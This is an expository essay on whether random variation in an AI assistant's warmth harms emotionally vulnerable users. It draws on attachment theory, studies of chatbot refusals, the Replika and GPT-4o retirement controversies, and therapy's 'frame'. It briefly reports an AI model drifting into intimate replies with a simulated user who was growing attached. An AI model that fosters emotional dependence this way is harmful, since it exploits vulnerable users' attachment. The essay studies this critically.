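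The users most afraid of rejection may be the least likely to dismiss a chatbot's tone as a quirk of the software. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier work in which attachment anxiety, a fear that other people will not be there when needed, was a better predictor than loneliness of seeing human qualities in things. Downey and Feldman found that insecurely attached young adults were also more sensitive to rejection. But these findings come from separate studies of different people, and applying them to chatbots is an inference.

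### Unpredictable care and steadily cool care

A user may learn something from a long series of an assistant's replies that they couldn't learn from any single one. According to attachment theory, developed by the psychiatrist John Bowlby, children form expectations about other people from how reliably their carers respond to them. Children who receive sensitive, consistent care come to expect acceptance. Later researchers described two common forms of insecurity. Avoidant children, whose carers tend to be steadily rejecting, play down their needs, while ambivalent children, whose carers tend to be inconsistent, cling and protest.

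Applied to assistants, the theory predicts that a steadily cool one would teach users to expect little from it and to confide less, while an unpredictable one would keep them hoping for comfort and checking each reply for signs of it. An anxious person could find the unpredictable assistant worse, even if it showed more kindness in total.

For adults, the claim that inconsistency does more harm than steady coolness is a reasonable hypothesis with little direct support. It extrapolates a long way from research on infants. A parent feeds and protects a child for years, and even there the association between the parent's behaviour and the child's security is modest. Studies of adults rely heavily on questionnaires, which show that insecure people tend to have less satisfying relationships, but not whether an inconsistent partner made them insecure or they were insecure already. Experiments such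 as *Attachment buffers the physiological impact of social exclusion* link attachment to how the body responds to a few minutes of exclusion in a game of Cyberball, but they don't compare erratic care with steady care.

Research on learning leads to a different prediction. Under intermittent reinforcement, an action brings a reward only some of the time. People and animals trained this way usually keep trying for longer after the rewards stop than those who were rewarded every time. One reason may be that they take longer to tell that the rewards have stopped. A single cool reply stands out if all of an assistant's earlier replies were warm, but if only half were, five cool replies in a row will still occur by chance about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so a user could sensibly keep trying.

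On this account, unpredictable warmth would keep a vulnerable user writing to the assistant rather than drive them away, perhaps even after the conversations had stopped helping them. Frequent use would then be poor evidence that the variation was harmless.

The effect of intermittent reinforcement is well established for simple actions such as pressing a lever. There is much less evidence that it explains why adults stay in unhappy relationships. It would also have little influence if cool replies are rare, because an assistant that is kind 99 times in 100 rewards its users nearly every time. The OpenAI models that Keeman and Keeman tested averaged close to 9 out of 10 for empathy. Intermittent reinforcement seems more relevant to a product whose warmth varies widely than to one that is only occasionally cool.

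### What happens when a chatbot refuses

Research on actual chatbots has paid more attention to refusals than to tone. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for psychological harm that occurs when safety rules suddenly cut off an emotional conversation. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the safeguard rather than the user's original problem. They describe a person who discloses something painful and feels safe to go on because the assistant replies sympathetically. The disclosure then triggers a safety rule, and the assistant switches to a scripted line such as "I can't continue this conversation". Ni and Yang argue that losing the connection when they need it most may make the person feel abandoned or ashamed and less willing to seek help from anyone.

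Ni and Yang's main example is an anonymous post on the social network RedNote. The writer had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted the conversation, leaving them distressed and isolated. Ni and Yang also cite earlier reports in which users called such refusals "arbitrary" or "unsettling" and complained of having to "fight with AI to get empathy". They compare the experience to a therapist ending treatment without notice, which professional ethics forbids, though they accept that a chatbot and its user don't have a therapeutic relationship.

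Ni and Yang present this as a concept to be tested, along with a gentler refusal procedure, and don't claim to have measured the harm. The user reports show that some people experience a refusal as rejection, but they can't show how often, because people who aren't bothered by a refusal have little reason to post about it. A refusal of this kind also stops the help and may end the conversation, as well as cooling the tone. A brisk reply changes only the tone, so evidence about refusals probably overstates the effect of coolness alone.

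Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested refusals in an experiment, although in a very different setting. They showed 599 US adults 18 factual questions each, on subjects such as health, law and physics, and revealed prepared answers, some correct and some false, as though an AI were typing them. Depending on the group, 0, 2 or 4 of the 18 answers were refusals, worded as "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly so. Some groups also got a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

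Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction with refusals, no reason given | Satisfaction with refusals, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

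Giving a reason clearly helped when there were two refusals. When there were four, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance, perhaps because the same excuse is less convincing by the fourth time. Without a reason, people disliked two refusals as much as four.

The benefit of giving a reason is loosely consistent with Downey and Feldman's laboratory finding that sensitive students felt no worse when they heard that time had run out. But Nahar and colleagues gave ordinary users factual questions, and none of the users had confided anything. They also measured satisfaction rather than rejection, and a person can be dissatisfied with a refusal without feeling rejected.

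Two other results are weak evidence that one bad reply doesn't spoil a whole conversation. Refusals did not reduce people's satisfaction with the answers they did get. Over all 18 replies, people who saw two explained refusals were only slightly less satisfied than people who saw none (3.21 compared with 3.38).

Nahar and colleagues also measured each person's need for cognitive closure, a dislike of uncertainty and unanswered questions. People who scored high rated the refusing systems worse overall. But the gap in satisfaction between an answer and a refusal was almost the same for people with a low, average or high need for closure, at about 1.9 to 2.0 points. Rejection sensitivity might also seem certain to affect how people react to a particular reply, yet turn out not to when somebody tests it with chatbots.

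### An experiment that would test it

None of these experiments gave emotionally vulnerable people an assistant whose warmth varied. A direct test would have to recruit people who differ in rejection sensitivity and give them assistants that have the same average warmth but differ in how much their warmth varies.

Participants could discuss real but moderate worries with an assistant over two weeks, receiving perhaps 30 replies each. People in acute crisis should not take part, and a clinician should be able to step in. For each message, a model would write many candidate replies that give the same advice at similar length. The software would then send one with the required warmth score out of 10, using scoring that human raters had tested beforehand.

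| Group | Warmth of the replies | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | All 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Varying | 80% at 8, 20% at 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Varying, with an explanation | The same, plus a notice that tone varies by chance | 7 | 2 |
| Steadily cool | All 3 | 3 | 0 |

The scores would only come close to these values. The software should choose the moments for cool replies at random. If the cool replies tended to follow the most painful disclosures, the experiment would be testing something much more like a safety refusal.

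Comparing the steady group with the varying group would show whether variation in warmth matters when the average is the same. But only the varying group receives replies that score 3, and these might hurt simply because they are cold. Comparing the varying group with the steadily cool group would separate the two explanations. If a reply that scores 3 hurts more after several kind replies than in a series of equally cool ones, the change itself is doing harm. If it hurts no more, the problem is coolness, and the remedy would be to make the cold replies warmer, whether or not the other replies became more uniform.

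The researchers should measure each step that would lead to harm, in order. Participants would rate how warm each reply seemed, to show whether they noticed the difference, and then how rejected they felt, using items like Downey and Feldman's. They would also say in their own words why they thought the assistant had answered that way, to show whether they blamed themselves, the software or the company. At the end, and again some weeks later, the researchers would measure distress and ask whether the participant had talked to anyone else about the problem.

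The hypothesis predicts a particular pattern in the results. In the equation

felt rejection = a + b × varying + c × sensitivity + d × (varying × sensitivity)

The variable "varying" is 1 for people in the varying group and 0 for those in the steady group, and "sensitivity" is the questionnaire score minus the average score. The number b is the effect of variation on a person of average sensitivity, and might be close to zero. The important number is d, the amount by which the effect grows with each extra point of sensitivity. An experiment on ordinary users that reported only the average effect could miss real harm to a minority.

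Such a study would need about 400 people in each of the two main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation. If researchers admitted only people who scored more than one standard deviation above the student average, about one volunteer in six would qualify, so they would have to screen some 5,000 people to fill both groups. Showing that the effect is larger in sensitive people than in others, by the same fifth of a standard deviation, would take roughly 3,200 participants. Downey and Feldman could use only 47 because they tested a much stronger provocation, a person walking out, than a brisk paragraph.

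The group with the explanation would test the sceptic's view. If its members noticed the cool replies but felt no more rejected than the steady group, then people can discount a machine's tone once they know why it changes, and a short notice might protect many users with very little effort. If sensitive participants felt just as rejected with the notice as without it, that would be consistent with the Cyberball finding that players were hurt even when they knew about the script.

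## What happened when Replika and ChatGPT changed their manner?

Companies have twice changed the manner of a chatbot that many users were already attached to. Replika's companions stopped engaging in erotic roleplay in February 2023, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many ChatGPT users found colder. Both changes are natural experiments, meaning that researchers didn't arrange them but can compare what people wrote before and after.

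### Replika removes erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika's parent company, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without telling them. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that had flirted back now bluntly replied "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users wrote of heartbreak and "sexual rejection", and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to their original companion.

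De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Their share of daily posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February and stayed high for nearly a month. The share fell by about 1 point between the same periods of 2022, and fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023. So the removal, or the uproar about it, very probably caused the rise.

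What happened to individual users is less clear, because the total number of posts quadrupled, from 93 a day to 374, and even positive posts more than doubled. The same people may have become unhappier, or unhappy people who rarely posted may have come to the forum to complain. Posts containing phrases about mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from about one a week to more than two a day, but were still only 0.65% of posts after the update.

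### Had the companion become someone else?

De Freitas and colleagues think people grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual, which they call identity discontinuity. To check whether users would feel grief or just annoyance at losing a good product, they first asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist and to rate their reactions on a 100-point scale. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their Replika as at losing their favourite app (both 75). But they expected to mourn the Replika more than any other product, at 64 compared with 47 for a favourite brand. Only a pet scored higher for mourning, at 75.

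In an experiment, the researchers then asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that the companion had become cold, lost interest in deep interactions and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Others read that it thought and acted as before. Half of each group also read that they could return to the earlier version. The table gives their average ratings for mourning.

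| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

This is the most useful result for questions about warmth, because the imagined companion keeps all its features and changes only how it treats the user. The effect was very large and was statistically linked to the feeling that the companion's identity had changed. But the scenario describes open rejection, which is far harsher than a brisk reply. Participants were also predicting their feelings, and people are often bad at predicting how upset they will be.

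The top row shows that, oddly, the offer of a way back nearly doubled the mourning score among people whose companion had not changed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people wonder whether the update had changed something they couldn't see. The score was still low and this explanation came after the fact, but merely suspecting a hidden change may be slightly upsetting.

Even an improvement could unsettle people. In a further experiment with 302 users, some imagined a companion that had become better at understanding language. They rated its identity as much less continuous than did users who imagined no change, and expected to mourn a little more (21 compared with 14). An assistant may therefore seem like someone else even if it has not become colder.

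*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, describes a survey of Replika users soon after the update. Users who saw a greater change in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse wellbeing. The survey can't show whether the perceived change came before the worse wellbeing, since someone who already felt low might be quicker to see a change.

### GPT-4o gives way to GPT-5

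ChatGPT is a general assistant, so its users had less reason than Replika's to expect a relationship. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored it for paying customers within days. A newer study by De Freitas and other colleagues, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compares this update with Replika's. Boles (2026) reports in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* that the team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

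| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mention mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both Replika and ChatGPT said their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger for Replika, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Daily averages in the earlier Replika analysis give about 25% negative posts before the update and 38% after it. The two analyses therefore agree on the share of negative posts after the update but not before it. They covered slightly different dates and may have classified posts differently.

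The figure of a fifth in the bottom row of the table is a share of only the posts that expressed a loss, not of all posts or all Replika users. It is based on words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", not on diagnoses. Boles notes that people who post on Reddit are also more likely to be heavy users. De Freitas expects that average users would react too, but less strongly.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review that discusses the same comparison, adds that people who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and a longing for the old version. That fits the idea that attachment makes a change more painful, but people with poor mental health may also be more likely to become attached.

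It isn't clear that GPT-5 was colder, though many users thought so. Keeman and Keeman found no drop in scored empathy between the OpenAI models they tested. Some of what users missed may also have been behavior that OpenAI meant to remove, and a reply that hurts a user may be one that a clinician would prefer. Clinicians working with OpenAI judged that its October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations that showed emotional reliance.

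### What the protesters objected to

Many of the protesters posted on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined all 1,482 distinct English-language posts that a search for the hashtag returned for 6–14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with some doing both. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Attachment was a major theme of the protest, but more than half of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

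Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people angrier. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights and fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of the others. There was no clear difference in the language of grief or betrayal. Anger at being overruled seems partly separate from sadness about losing a companion, and a company could provoke that anger without changing an assistant's warmth.

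The posts came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by content. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% appealed to users' rights. Even 6,270 accounts is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

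Posting peaked in February 2026, when GPT-4o left ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) announced the removal on 29 January and acknowledged that it had restored the model the previous summer partly because some subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said that newer models now let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at about 100,000 people. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so the share among them must have been higher.

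These users protested more than in August, despite having two weeks' notice. But by then the movement had had six months to organise, and this time the removal was meant to be permanent, so the larger protest doesn't show that notice is useless. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), found that people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached.

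### How users explain the change to themselves

In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), the MIT researchers Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn investigated why the same update can devastate one person and barely bother another. They started with 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI companions. In a random sample of 500, 10% discussed the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI. They then used a language model to find similar posts in the whole collection and closely read about 800, stopping when further posts revealed nothing new.

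They concluded that a user's reaction depends less on the technical event than on how the user explains it. Users who saw the companion as more human, giving it a name and calling it "she" or "he", wrote about heartbreak, whereas those who called it "it" mostly complained about poor service. Reactions also depended on whether the loss seemed permanent. Users who thought they could undo it often kept trying, sometimes for a long time. One kept feeding old conversations back into the software, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again".

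Users also differed over who was responsible. Many imagined the companion as separate from the company's software, so they could believe it was still intact but "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and they tried to rescue it. Others thought the companion itself had changed or had chosen to leave, and they rarely discussed bringing it back.

These patterns are plausible but not firmly established. They come from the researchers' reading of posts, and people who are already desperate may look for different explanations from people who are calm. The paper is also inconsistent in places. In the text, people who considered the loss final move towards acceptance, but the summary table lists repeated attempts to fix the companion as their usual response too.

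The pattern most relevant to a reply that is cool by chance is one in which the researchers could not identify what had triggered the change. Users in that group thought the AI had broken up with them. Like Downey and Feldman's sensitive students, they may have felt rejected partly because they had no innocent explanation. It is unclear from the posts how many of these apparent breakups began with random variation, rather than with an update the user hadn't heard about or a role-play that took an unwelcome turn.

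### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced a change that was much closer to random variation. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) set out a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those where the system detected acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to what he called "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users. He said that OpenAI was testing these switches on "sensitive and emotional topics", one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

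So a user could get five replies from GPT-4o, a sixth from a different model, and then more from GPT-4o, with no notice of either switch. The Decoder cites one user's technical review, which found that even harmless personal messages often went to the stricter model. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users couldn't turn the system off, and one complained of "silent overrides". Wu found that about 8% of the #Keep4o posts with interpretable content were mainly about routing and similar changes to how the model behaved.

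The complaints show that some people notice a temporary change in an assistant's manner even when nobody announces it at the time. But they can't be used to estimate how many switches went unnoticed, because people don't complain about changes they haven't noticed. Users could also discuss the changes on social media, where they soon found that others had had the same experience.

Because the user's words trigger routing, a person might learn that the assistant's manner changes whenever they mention something painful, and so have good reason to stop mentioning such things. Random variation doesn't depend on what the user says, although a worried person may think it does.

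OpenAI could use its own records to estimate how switching models affects distressed users. Suppose the router scores each message for distress and switches models above a threshold. People whose messages scored just above and just below it would be almost equally distressed, but only those above would get a reply from the other model. If those above more often ended the conversation or stopped confiding, the switch would be the likely cause. No such analysis appears to have been published, and it couldn't separate the effect of tone from that of other differences between the models.

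### What carries over to a randomly cool reply

Random variation differs from all three changes in ways that affect how a person might interpret it.

| | Replika's removal of roleplay | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Emotional routing | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks | Days for paying users in 2025, permanent in 2026 | One message at a time | Usually one reply |
| Cause | Company decision | Company decision | Company rule and the user's message | Chance |
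| Can other users confirm it? | Yes | Yes | Often | No |

A lasting change is much easier to notice. Suppose an assistant's replies average 8 out of 10 for warmth, with a standard deviation of 1, and an update lowers the average to 7. A single reply that scores 7 wouldn't show that anything had changed, since about one in six replies scored 7 or lower before the update. But the average of 25 independent replies would normally have been between 7.6 and 8.4, so an average of 7 would be clear evidence of a change. Users don't score replies, but after a few weeks they have a good basis for saying that the assistant is different.

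Users of an assistant whose warmth varies randomly probably wouldn't feel the same grief, because grief depends on believing that something is gone, and the assistant's next reply will usually be warm again. They probably wouldn't be angry about lost choice either, because random variation doesn't remove any option they had. Replika's companion also flatly refused something it used to do, so its users' reaction is partly evidence about refusals. But a feeling of rejection could discourage someone from writing the next message even if it lasted only a moment.

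The size of the reaction to these changes can't be used to estimate the harm from one cool reply. Do and colleagues compared 30 disruptions on 19 platforms, from shutdowns to changes of model, and found immediate rises in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on the related Reddit forums. Several kinds of distress rose more where the change cut off more of the relationship. But except where users lost the companion entirely, the researchers included an event only if users had reacted badly to it. They therefore left out the minor updates that people ignored, which would show how small a change must be to have no effect.

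Other findings seem more likely to apply to small changes in warmth. The updates show that people can feel rejected by software even when they know that a company made the decision, which suggests that people can take a program's tone personally. Users who regard a chatbot as a partner may be most at risk. If they suffer more from a large change, they are probably also more sensitive to a small one, though nobody has tested this.

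The MIT findings about attempts to fix a companion may apply even more strongly to random variation in warmth. Trying again rarely brings the old companion back after a real update, but it often works when the variation is random, because the same message may well get a warm reply the second time. That could reassure users that the coolness meant nothing. It could also teach an anxious person to keep regenerating replies until one sounds kind enough, which would be consistent with intermittent reinforcement.

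Updates may also change how people interpret later chance variation. A person who has lost one version of an assistant without warning has good reason to suspect it could happen again. When the person whose sister cancelled gets a brisk reply, they might wonder whether OpenAI has switched the model, the system has flagged their message, or the assistant is tired of them too. The doubled mourning score among people whose companion hadn't changed is slight evidence that such suspicion alone can hurt. If so, the same random variation would do more harm in a product with a history of unannounced changes than in one that users trust to stay the same.

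## What does a therapist keep constant, and why?

Psychotherapists have long argued over how steady they need to be with vulnerable people. Much of the argument is about the therapeutic frame, the fixed conditions under which therapy takes place. Psychiatric Times' *The Therapeutic Attitude in Psychotherapy* defines it as the ground rules for meeting arrangements, boundaries and the therapist's attitude toward the patient. A therapist's tone can change a good deal within those rules, and the same therapist may be gentle one week and press a client on an awkward subject the next.

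If that distinction also applies to AI, an assistant's wording and even its tone could vary without harm, as long as certain other things stayed the same. But therapists' reasons for the frame come mostly from clinical experience and psychoanalytic theory, and an assistant differs from a therapist in several important ways.

### What stays fixed and what can vary

Psychoanalysis, the source of most writing on the frame, has the strictest arrangements. The International Psychoanalytical Association's dictionary describes sessions of 45 or 50 minutes, three to five times a week, usually for years. The time, the room and the fee stay the same. *The Interplay of Frame and Process in the Work of Symbolisation* also includes holiday breaks and the charge for a cancelled session. The therapist keeps the client's disclosures confidential and stays in one role, so the two do not become friends or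 go into business together.

The therapist's stance is harder to define. Winnicott (1958), a British paediatrician and analyst, tried to describe it in *Through paediatrics to psycho analysis* by listing twelve features of Freud's way of working. Some concern the room, which is quiet and comfortably warm, with no light shining in the patient's face. Others concern the analyst, who turns up on time, stays awake, takes a positive interest, doesn't moralise and doesn't retaliate when the patient is hostile. None of this requires the analyst to be sweet all the time. In Winnicott's account the analyst also expresses hate, by charging a fee and ending the hour strictly on time.

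The therapist can still decide how softly to speak, how deep to go, how much to challenge and when to say nothing. Winnicott describes an important hour in which he had to stay absolutely still, only breathing. The patient told him afterwards, "Now I know you can do my analysis." Another patient might have found the same hour unbearable.

According to the IPA dictionary, Freud sat behind the couch partly so that his facial expressions wouldn't give patients material for interpretation. Users of a text assistant can't see a face either, but they also lack other signs of attention, such as a person in the chair, so the wording has to convey both tone and stance. A therapist who says flatly that people cancel plans for many reasons is still there listening for the next half hour, but when an assistant writes the same sentence, a user could easily mistake a change of tone for a change of stance.

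### The reasons therapists give

*Riflessioni sul setting psicoanalitico nella storia della teoria della tecnica*, an Italian history of technique, describes how analysts once treated interpretation as the core of the method and the frame as peripheral. In recent decades they have almost reversed that ranking.

In 1952, the British psychoanalyst Marion Milner compared the therapy setting to a picture frame. A frame marks off the reality inside the painting from the one outside, and she thought the limits of a session did the same. A client can rage at the therapist or declare love, and both can treat it as something to understand, although it would mean something different in ordinary life.

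José Bleger, an Argentine analyst, made what was probably the first systematic study of the frame in 1967. No Subject's *Framework of the psychoanalytic treatment* reports that he called it a "non-process", made of constants "within whose bounds the process takes place". The IPA dictionary explains that the patient's unconscious fantasies about the frame stay hidden until something disrupts it. A client might give no thought to the therapist's punctuality for a year and then be badly shaken by the first missed appointment. Bleger traced this to a fantasy of being fused with the mother's body, but one can accept the observation without accepting that explanation. If he was right, surveys will tend to underestimate how much people depend on an assistant's steadiness, because someone who has only ever had warm replies may sincerely say that the tone doesn't matter to them.

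Winnicott's reason comes closest to the concern about chatbots, because he thought unpredictability was itself harmful. Writing about infants, he argued that no mother adapts perfectly to her baby, and that the baby's developing mind compensates by learning to allow for her failures and even predict them. This works much better if her care is steady. He thought variable care was traumatic because it was unpredictable, and that it "annuls the good effect of occasional bouts of extremely sensitive adaptation". His view is nearly the opposite of the suggestion that users loved GPT-4o for its occasional flashes of insight.

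Winnicott also thought that very ill patients would suffer most when the analyst was late. An ordinary patient might get angry, and they could then talk about the anger. But very ill patients went through phases when everything depended on punctuality, and if the analyst was late, no work could be done that day. Some of these patients came late themselves because they had no hope that the analyst would be on time. Similarly, a user might stop confiding in an assistant to avoid finding out whether its reply will be kind.

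Robert Langs, an American psychoanalyst, considered managing the frame the most important thing a therapist does (Lothane, 1983, *Robert Langs*). He believed that patients unconsciously notice every departure from its rules and respond in disguise, through dreams and stories. Leo Stone, a more orthodox analyst who thought Langs's position "Calvinist", once gave an extra session to an anxious patient who had asked for pills. The patient then dreamed of chewed-up pills and two worms. Langs took this to mean that the patient saw the extra hour as "a dangerous contaminated gratification".

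### How good is the evidence?

Langs's method can't settle that dispute. In *Boundaries & Frames*, Langs (1989) applied the same ideas to teaching. When a teacher refused to excuse a student from an exam, the student wrote a story about a firm but loving grandfather, which Langs interpreted as a benefit of keeping the frame. Another student was pleased when his teacher invited him to a private seminar in her home, but he then began arriving late for his regular class and wrote about a thief who trapped young men in her house. Langs interpreted this as harm from breaking the frame. He added that people who depart from the ideal frame suffer for it, though they probably won't notice. If evidence is interpreted this way, hardly anything could count against the theory. Lothane makes a related criticism, that nobody can be sure whether a patient is really talking about the therapist, and points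 out that Langs took his clinical examples from students he supervised, not from his own practice.

Disruptions that therapists didn't choose are a little more informative. *Working through multiple crises* reports interviews with therapists in Lebanon, whose main experience was insecurity as outside events disrupted their work. Most of them had never worked online before, and they were unsure how it affected their relationships with patients. But working online let them keep seeing patients and even take on new ones, so their work survived a large change of setting. The study relies on the therapists' accounts, so it can't show how the patients fared. The patients also presumably understood why the setting had changed, unlike a person who gets an unexpectedly cool reply.

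In *Lockdown and adolescent mental health*, a psychotherapist asks whether telephone sessions can keep the steady rhythm of the fifty-minute session. Trials with adults have generally found that therapy works about as well by video as in person, so a shared room seems unnecessary for many common problems. Many clients never had the ideal frame anyway. A practitioner writing in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes how working conditions in the National Health Service repeatedly contradict the frame in the literature.

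These examples concern the setting and not the therapist's manner. To test Winnicott's idea on therapists, researchers could score the warmth of many sessions and fit an equation such as:

client's improvement = a + b × average warmth + c × spread of warmth

If unpredictability is harmful in itself, c should be negative, meaning that when two therapists have the same average warmth, the clients of the more variable one improve less. Winnicott, Bleger and Langs offered clinical observations but did not measure this. Even a negative c might not show that unpredictability causes harm, since a therapist's manner might vary more with clients who were already doing badly.

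### The case for small failures

Winnicott is also the best-known defender of imperfect care. His "good-enough" mother adapts closely to her baby at first and then less closely as the child becomes able to cope. He saw something similar in analysis. After the analyst had adapted carefully to a patient for a long time, the patient would single out one of the analyst's failures because it resembled a failure in the patient's early care. The patient could then feel angry about the original failure, perhaps for the first time.

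Heinz Kohut, who founded a branch of psychoanalysis called self psychology, thought that clients could benefit from a therapist's small misunderstandings if the therapist recognised them. The client would gradually learn to provide the missing comfort without help, through a process Kohut called optimal frustration. He saw no need to create such lapses on purpose, because even good therapists make enough of them by accident. Howard Bacal, a later analyst in the same tradition, doubted that frustration was what helped and emphasised responses that fit the client's needs.

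Winnicott and Kohut both attached conditions to these ideas that random variation in an assistant's warmth doesn't meet. The failure must be small enough for the particular person, it must come against a background of reliable care, and somebody must notice it and help make sense of it. It is reasonable to argue that an occasional brisk reply might teach the person whose sister cancelled that a flat sentence isn't a rejection, but sampling varies the warmth of replies without regard to what that person can bear.

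Other therapists defend flexibility in the rules themselves. Sándor Ferenczi, a Hungarian colleague of Freud's, believed that insisting on the traditional setting could endanger the treatment of seriously ill patients, and that analysts should use tact to adapt their technique to each patient. More recent critics argue that a dogmatic frame encourages clients to conform and makes therapists less responsive to differences between them. Even Langs warned teachers that taking too rigid a position was usually a sign of their own difficulties.

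Ferenczi wanted to relax the rules for the patient's benefit. This seems to conflict with Winnicott's view that the most ill patients most needed reliability, but Winnicott also changed what he did to benefit a patient, even sitting motionless for an hour. Neither was defending a therapist whose attention varies for reasons unrelated to the patient, which is the closest human equivalent of random variation in an AI assistant's warmth.

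### Where the comparison with an assistant breaks down

A therapist and client agree on what the therapy is for, so they can judge whether an uncomfortable session is helping. Someone who confides in ChatGPT at night may have asked it for a spreadsheet formula in the same window that afternoon, with nothing like Milner's frame to separate the two kinds of conversation.

An AI assistant has no fixed hour either. *Beyond the black box* argues that the limits of therapy are useful partly because they frustrate people. The therapist isn't always available, the client feels disappointed or angry, and working through those feelings helps the client to mature. An AI that is always available could let people avoid that work. This argument is theoretical, and it seems most persuasive for people who could otherwise see a therapist. It is weaker for users who have no other listener, and for them steadiness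 matters more.

A therapist is also one person, who answers to a professional body and can ask the next week why a client went quiet. No individual has that responsibility for an assistant's replies. A therapist and client can also plan the end of therapy together, whereas a company decides when to retire a model.

For some attached users, a better comparison than a therapist may be the blanket or teddy bear that a small child can't sleep without. Winnicott wrote that such an object must never change unless the child changes it, and that it must seem to give warmth. Parents let it get dirty because washing it would break the continuity. Some people described GPT-4o and their Replika companions in rather similar terms. But a child's blanket loses its meaning over the years, and in Winnicott's account nobody mourns it.

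*Psychoanalytic psychotherapies and the free energy principle* divides the setting into three nested layers. The outermost is the institution and society, the next is the consulting room and its arrangements, and the innermost is the therapist's attitude. For an AI assistant, the company that provides it corresponds to the outermost layer and its persona to the innermost, but it has very little that corresponds to the consulting room.

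| Part of the frame | In therapy | Nearest counterpart in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A regular hour with a known end | None, though a usage limit may stop the conversation at any point |
| Place | The same room or video call | An app that people also use for everything else |
| Fee | Agreed with the therapist | Free use or a subscription |
| Confidentiality | A professional duty | The company's privacy policy |
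| Goals and ending | Agreed between therapist and client | None |
| Role | Therapist, and nothing else | The intended persona |
| Limits | Explained early on | Safety rules |
| Stance | Interest without retaliation | Some care in every reply to a distressed user |
| Notice of change | Holidays and endings announced in advance | Announcements of model updates and switches |

The last four rows carry over reasonably well to an AI assistant, and a different kind of change threatens each one. Persona drift can break the role. Llama's intimate replies to a simulated user who was growing more attached were warm, but a therapist who talked that way would be abandoning the role. By the standards of the frame, that is probably worse than a brisk paragraph.

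Therapists have limits, and may have to break confidentiality if a client is in danger, but they normally explain this at the start. A chatbot's user may discover a limit only when the chatbot refuses a request. A company also fails to give notice when it updates or switches the model without telling users. It can give notice without making the assistant's tone any steadier.

Random variation mainly affects the stance, and it breaks the frame only if a reply is so cool that the user can't find any care in it. The brisk reply about the sister is borderline by that standard, because it takes the problem seriously and gives sensible advice but never acknowledges that the user is hurt.

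## Does repairing a hurtful reply help, and can models do it?

Therapists misjudge their clients too, and researchers call the resulting strain a rupture. Repair means noticing the rupture, acknowledging it and restoring cooperation. Clients whose therapists repair ruptures tend to do better than those whose therapists don't, though it is unclear how much of the difference the repair causes. Current models can usually write a decent first step of a repair, as long as the user gives some sign that something is wrong.

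### Withdrawal and confrontation

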